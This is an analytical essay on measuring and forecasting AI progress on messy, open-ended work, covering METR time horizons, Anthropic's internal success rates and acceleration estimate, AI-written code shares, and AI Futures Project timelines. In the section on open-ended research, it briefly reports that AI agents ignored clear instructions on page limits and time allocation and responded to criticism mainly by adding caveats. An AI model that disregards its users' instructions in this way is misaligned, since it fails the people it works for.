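Anthropic also has records of how Claude does on its employees' most open-ended problems, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer will look like. Claude succeeded in 76% of these sessions in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, which means its odds of success grew about ninefold. METR's formula, with its recent doubling time of 3.6 months, implies that the odds would grow only 2.7-fold over the same period. Taken at face value, these records are strong evidence against slower progress on messy work.

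Several things could have inflated the gain. Another copy of Claude judged the sessions, counting them as successes when the agent clearly did what the user asked without needing correction. Engineers may have learned which problems to hand over and how to describe them. Some tasks in this group start with little information but give quick feedback. In one case, an upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude access to the computers with very little explanation. Claude found the faulty setting in about two hours, when Anthropic would normally expect it to take two to three days. Claude could test settings until the crash stopped, but nobody can test research directions that way when choosing one.

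Anthropic tested research judgement more directly with 129 moments at which its researchers had taken an unhelpful detour. Each model received the work up to that point and proposed a next step. A copy of Claude, shown how the session had ended, rated the model's step better than the human's 51% of the time for Claude Opus 4.5 and 64% for Claude Mythos Preview, which came about five months later. In 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a good choice, it rated the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time. Models were improving at this kind of decision, but the 64% covers only moments when the researcher had gone wrong, so it doesn't show that models make better decisions than people in general.

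### METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace

In the summer and autumn of 2026, METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying whether AI was accelerating the company's research. They conducted about 15 interviews with employees and examined internal data. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026).

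The estimate draws on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than other companies do. Including recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

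METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. On a simple reading, Anthropic would have progressed about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI, and 2 times as fast with it. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic is developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's claim is narrower, because it covers improvement on well-specified tasks, and METR is uncertain how far this carries over to wider abilities. The research behind the improvement was messy, so the result suggests that AI is useful in messy work. But people directed that research, and METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own.

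Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other AI developers. Much of what METR saw had several plausible interpretations, and both METR's and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain about how to combine it. The forecasts that use the figure of two therefore depend partly on trust in METR's judgement.

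### Code written by AI

Companies also publish figures for how much of their work AI does. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026 and over 90% of its code contributions in September, according to Infobae's account of a securities filing. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic based the estimate on ratings by its own models, and people still supervised the work.

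These shares are a poor guide to speed. Anthropic engineers merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, which Anthropic says almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. For the third quarter, it gave a multiple of more than 45 for daily code contributed per engineer. The two measures may differ somewhat, but nothing in METR's assessment suggests that research sped up by nearly that much. Usage is no better as a measure of output. According to Udinmwen, some OpenAI researchers run up computing bills of as much as $23,000 a day for coding agents.

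Staff opinions have similar problems. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic researchers, the median answer was that Claude Mythos Preview let them produce four times as much as they could without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls it very unlikely that AI was as useful as having every employee do everything, including thinking and attending meetings, four times as fast.

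Much faster coding can have a small effect on research as a whole. Suppose writing code takes up 30% of a project and AI makes it ten times as fast. The project still takes 73% as long as before, so it finishes only 1.37 times as fast. To double the pace, AI would have to make more than half of the work ten times as fast. Anthropic has already found that human code review has become a bottleneck.

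According to Decrypt, Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and the company attributed one model's unusually high score to more computing power and investment. In late November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of its leaders, told an interviewer that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains. The two statements may refer to different periods, but they also show that a company's account of how much AI speeds up its work depends heavily on what it chooses to measure.

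### Comparing the designs

| Evidence | Main strength | Main weakness | What people contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's trials | Chance decides who uses AI, so other differences are unlikely to explain the result | Tools change within months, and developers avoid working without AI | Their own tasks, knowledge of the code and final checks |
| Transcripts and usage records | Current, and drawn from a huge variety of work | Users hand over what they expect to succeed | The choice of task, the plan and corrections |
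| Company figures and METR's visit | Detailed data on the newest models | Outsiders can't check most of it, and output is easier to count than value | Research priorities, supervision and review |

In its account of a survey on AI use, METR (2026) regards surveys as a cheap addition to these methods but a flawed one, mainly because people struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately. Better data of any of these kinds would still reflect people and AI working together. A higher success rate could therefore mean that AI has become better at messy work, that people have become better at tidying the work before giving it to AI, or both.

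To separate these, a company could list all the tasks its staff faced in a week, before anyone decided which to give to AI. It could pick some at random and give an agent the same documents and access as an employee, but no help. Managers would grade the results without knowing whether a person or an agent had done the work. If the company repeated this every six months with the same grading standard, it would learn whether success on messy work was growing as fast as METR's horizons. Epoch AI's test on its own employees' work comes closest, but it has only 11 tasks, and Epoch AI picked them.

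## What the gap means for forecasts

Nobody has run a test like this for long enough to show a trend, so forecasters have to assume how progress on messy work compares with progress on METR's tasks. The assumption can matter more than the latest horizon figure. If messiness only shortens horizons by a constant factor, AI will probably reach each milestone on messy work one or two years later than on tidy work. If horizons on messy work also grow more slowly, the delay gets longer with every milestone. If the work needs an ability that isn't improving, forecasters can't use METR's chart to predict when AI will be able to do it.

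### How long the delay would be

Suppose that messiness divides every time horizon by k, and that horizons double equally fast on both kinds of work. To reach the same milestone on messy work, models need log₂ k more doublings:

delay = doubling time × log₂ k

| Messy horizons are shorter by a factor of | Delay if horizons double every 3.6 months | Delay if horizons double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
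| 3 | 6 months | 11 months |
| 10 | 12 months | 23 months |
| 50 | 20 months | 40 months |

A k of 3 is the corrected estimate for code graded by maintainers instead of by tests, and a k of 50 is within the range METR found for computer use. The date depends on the logarithm of k, so even a large mistake about k changes it fairly little. At the recent pace, raising k from 10 to 50 adds about eight months. Someone who expects fast progress can therefore accept that messy work is much harder for AI and barely change their forecast.

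A difference in growth rates affects distant milestones more than near ones. If horizons double every 3.6 months on tidy tasks and every 7.2 months on messy ones, the ratio between them also doubles every 7.2 months. The next table starts from a 40-hour horizon on tidy tasks and shows how long models would take to reach horizons of one working month (167 hours) and one working year (2,000 hours).

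| Horizons on messy work | Time to one month | Time to one year |
|---|---|---|
| Same as on tidy work | 7 months | 20 months |
| Ten times shorter, growing equally fast | 19 months | 32 months |
| Same today, growing half as fast | 15 months | 41 months |
| Ten times shorter, growing half as fast | 39 months | 65 months |

The tenfold difference in level delays both the one-month and one-year horizons by 12 months. Halving the growth rate delays the one-month horizon by seven months but the one-year horizon by 20.

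Neither calculation works if a job depends on an ability that doesn't grow with time horizons. Suppose a job requires noticing that the request rests on a false premise, and a model notices this 30% of the time however long its horizon is. Its success rate can never exceed 30%, so it has no 50% horizon on such jobs and no value of k is correct. If the 30% later rose to 60%, a model with a 40-hour tidy horizon would go from having no 50% horizon on these jobs to having one of about six hours, by METR's formula with the slope of 0.86 used earlier. Forecasters could not have predicted this change from a chart of horizons.

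Progress in computer chess didn't carry over to other kinds of work. Epoch AI cites a calculation by Tamay Besiroglu in which chess programs of the early 1990s had time horizons of hours or days. The conversion from chess ratings to hours is speculative, but those programs couldn't do an hour of office work. Today's models are much more general, so chess mainly shows that a long horizon on one kind of task doesn't guarantee a long horizon on another.

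### METR's forecast of month-long tasks

Kwa and colleagues extended their seven-month doubling trend and predicted that AI would be able to automate many month-long software tasks within five years if their results carried over to real software work. Their comparison of messier and tidier tasks only weakly supports that assumption.

In a January 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa stood by the long-run trend and its prediction of a one-month horizon in 2030. If horizons instead doubled every 3.6 months, the pace that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2025, the horizon on tidy tasks would reach one month in mid-2027. The horizon on messy tasks would not reach one month until early 2030 if it were a tenth as long and grew half as fast.

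Kwa is much less sure what such a horizon would mean. METR's tasks are self-contained, while most months-long projects involve other people. An AI with a three-year horizon might be able to replace someone who gets regular feedback from a manager, or it might need no feedback at all. METR can't tell which, because none of its tasks involve repeated human interaction. Kwa also warns that doubling the horizon doesn't double the amount of work that AI can automate. An AI that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each failure will take a person longer to fix.

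In 2025 he guessed that horizons would double every three to four months on well-defined tasks that companies can train on, and every seven months on more realistic work. METR's November figure matches the first guess, but there is still no comparable measurement for the second.

### Why people still write their own emails

When METR published its first time-horizon chart, the best models had a time horizon of about an hour. People still wrote their own emails, even though most emails take less than an hour to write. Epoch AI gave three reasons for this gap: time horizons vary enormously between kinds of work, many jobs need far more than 50% reliability, and real tasks are hard to separate from everything else a person knows and does.

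The essay illustrated the third reason with emails its author had received. A model could write a fluent reply to someone offering a job, but it had no information on whether he was interested or when he was free. It couldn't follow up on a conversation about a project without a record of what had been said. Access to a calendar would solve part of the problem. Fully automating email might require companies to record in-person conversations, which would raise privacy and security problems and change how people behave at work.

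This argument assumes that context is hard to supply, however capable the model is. If so, longer horizons on METR's tasks wouldn't remove the obstacle, but a company that recorded its meetings and opened its files to AI might remove much of it within months. In Epoch AI's later test on its own employees' work, models with roughly a new employee's context still fell well short, which suggests that access to context isn't enough.

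Epoch AI also concluded that METR's doubling time deserved more attention than the current horizon. That advice makes sense if the horizon for real work is shorter but grows at the same rate. It fits the email example poorly, because a model doesn't learn someone's preferences by becoming able to do longer programming tasks.

### Forecasts that events overtook

On 14 January 2026, Cotra forecast that the best time horizon on METR's software tasks would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February. It solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, but only four reliably. By 5 March, Cotra expected a year-end time horizon of more than 100 hours. METR's November figure of about a working week is at the top of her January range and well below her March guess,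 though the comparison is loose because METR changed its tasks in between.

Cotra limited both forecasts to software tasks like METR's, whose instructions she notes are not highly precise. She thought agents already had horizons of more than 100 hours on some extremely well-specified projects, such as writing a C compiler. That was at least eight times Claude Opus 4.6's measured horizon, so clearer instructions can make a large difference even within software.

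Cotra also questions whether very long tasks are a distinct challenge. A software project that would take one person many months often consists of tasks that take a few weeks each. If an AI manager could divide up a project for other AI agents, an 80-hour horizon might be enough for a project of any size. She doubts that this will fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months. The manager would have to know what the project is for and how each part affects the others. Context and judgement would then limit AI even if every agent could complete its own part.

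*METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, an early 2026 post, argued that either AI would reach top scores on benchmarks without becoming able to do most human work, progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, or AI with broadly human-level abilities would arrive in the late 2020s, and that more than one of these could be true. The author's best guess was a slowdown, but METR's November figure shows no sign of one, which makes the other two possibilities more likely. Which of those two is right depends largely on whether success on tidy benchmarks carries over to messy work.

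### The AI Futures Project turns away from horizons

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, used METR's time horizons to predict when AI would take over programming at a leading AI company. Its milestone is an automated coder, an AI the company would rather keep than its human software engineers. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

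By August the group had found two serious weaknesses in this method. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) write in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it is unclear what horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. People also disagree strongly about how much horizon growth will speed up, and Kwa had found that changing a single setting for this speed-up could move the group's predicted date anywhere from 2028 to 2050. If a finite horizon is enough, uncertainty about its length matters much less, because requiring three years instead of one moves the predicted date back by less than six months at the recent pace of growth.

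The group now prefers to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo's median estimates are a current speed-up of 2x, a speed-up of 20x for an automated coder, and a doubling time of five months for the excess over 1x. At that rate, the excess grows from 1 to 19 in 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028 for the automated coder.

This method starts from real programming, so its baseline already includes the effects of messiness. But a twofold speed-up is possible even if AI does nothing for half of the work, while a twentyfold speed-up requires that no more than 5% of the work take as long as before. The later doublings must therefore come from tasks that programmers now do themselves, which are likely to be the messiest. The extrapolation assumes that the trend will not slow when AI has to speed up those tasks.

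The group sharply shortened its timelines on 10 November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They count AI researchers as superhuman, roughly, if a company would choose them alone over the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

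Their biggest reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. They calculated that AI alone had multiplied the pace by about 1.7. In August, even Kokotajlo's model had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November.

The capability index behind METR's estimate used to rise by about 15 points a year and now rises by about 29. Most of the tests in the index have clear goals and results that are easy to check, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news article. Yet one of the group's main methods uses the recent pace of progress to predict research taste, roughly the skill of choosing which experiments are worth running. The method assumes that this skill will keep improving along with performance on checkable tests.

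That extrapolation gives July or September 2027. If research taste improved at half the expected rate from now on, the remaining time would double, moving the dates to about March or July 2028. The milestone is so close that a trend difference of this size wouldn't overturn the forecast. The forecast would be badly wrong only if research taste, or something else the job needs, had almost stopped improving.

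### A "growing chasm"

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But they think people and organisations will change more slowly than the technology, and that this will determine how quickly AI affects society.

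In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing for each. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on either question. Each paper's original authors rejected the agents' version.

The agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but dropped them after tests on poor or artificial data. According to AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, they gave up their most ambitious aims within a day and never fundamentally changed course. When an AI reviewer criticised their results, they mostly added caveats. Poor judgement wasn't the only problem, because they also ignored clear instructions about page limits and how to divide their time.

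Two papers are enough to show that agents can fail at open-ended research after completing the engineering. But the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. More importantly, only repeated tests can show whether the gap is growing, and the researchers plan to repeat this one with newer models.

Naam offers more direct evidence that the gap is widening. He finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicted. But four months at one company is a short record, and employees may have given better models harder work. Freelance projects provide evidence against a widening gap, since success on the Remote Labor Index has grown at least as fast as METR's trend would predict. If the gap stayed constant, Naam's estimate of a 33-fold difference between benchmark-based horizons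 and OpenAI's internal ones would mean a delay of about 18 months at the recent pace. His 41-fold estimate for Google would mean about 19 months.

### Does automating AI research require messy skills?

AI could speed up AI research a great deal without being able to do a typical office job. Much of that research produces results that a program can measure, such as how fast a model runs or how well it scores on a test. An agent can try 50 versions of a training program and keep the best one, but an office task such as sending a customer an invoice has to be done right the first time.

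Extra attempts can also make up for weak judgement. Suppose an experienced researcher chooses a worthwhile experiment one time in five and an AI does so one time in 20. The AI can find as many worthwhile experiments by running four times as many in total, provided it is clear from the results which ones were worthwhile. A company could then make progress by using more computing power, even before AI had good research taste.

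The same example shows the limits of the strategy. Running four times as many experiments takes about four times as much computing power, and some results take months to interpret. The agents in the two-paper experiment also left resources unused, spending less than half of their budget for AI services and stopping with hours left.

*AI as Normal Technology* expects AI to make rapid progress on narrow, measurable goals such as efficiency, but doubts that this will lead to broad self-improvement. Its main argument is that the slowest part of the work holds back the whole, which also limits the value of faster coding. Even if AI made 90% of research a hundred times faster, research as a whole would go only about nine times as fast. Other limits may become visible only when current ones disappear, as energy supply did once companies began building enormous data centres.

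These arguments concern two milestones, speeding up research and replacing every researcher. METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests that AI can roughly double the pace of research while people still make the important decisions. To replace every researcher, AI would have to make those decisions too. The AI Futures Project expects the speedup to lead quickly to full replacement, partly because faster research should also improve AI's judgement. Kapoor and his colleagues think remaining obstacles could slow or prevent that step.

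### How to read a new horizon figure

Suppose METR reports that a new model has a time horizon of 80 hours and that horizons still double every 3.6 months. The following steps give a rough idea of what this means for a particular job.

1. Check the confidence interval and how many of the long tasks have measured human times. Small choices in the analysis matter more when a model solves nearly everything in the suite. When METR corrected one modelling mistake, recent models' 50% horizons fell by up to 20%. Nguyen and Fithian recommend also looking at plots of how human time relates to difficulty for AI.
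2. Find out whether the tasks have changed since the previous figure. In January 2026, the doubling time for models released since 2024 fell from 109 to 89 days when METR (2026) changed its suite.
3. Choose the success rate that the job needs. For 80%, divide the horizon by about five, which leaves 16 hours.
4. Convert from a newcomer's hours to those of an experienced employee. With the lowest ratio from METR's own code, 5.5, the 16 hours become about three.
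5. Allow for stricter grading if a person has to accept the work. Dividing by three, as in the code-review study, leaves about one hour.
6. Turn the combined factor into a delay. Here it is 5 × 5.5 × 3, or about 83, which means 23 months at the current pace. If horizons on this kind of work double only every 7.2 months, the same growth takes 46 months.
7. Look for any part of the job that AI has never done reliably at any length, such as deciding which duplicate customers to merge. Test that part separately, because the calculation can't predict when AI will be able to do it.

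The three factors overlap. For example, a newcomer's lack of context causes some of the faults that lead reviewers to reject work, so multiplying all three probably makes AI seem further from being able to do the job than it is. The factors also come from software work and from models released in 2024 and 2025. A company could replace them with its own by giving a current model 20 or 30 recent jobs and recording how long its employees took on each.
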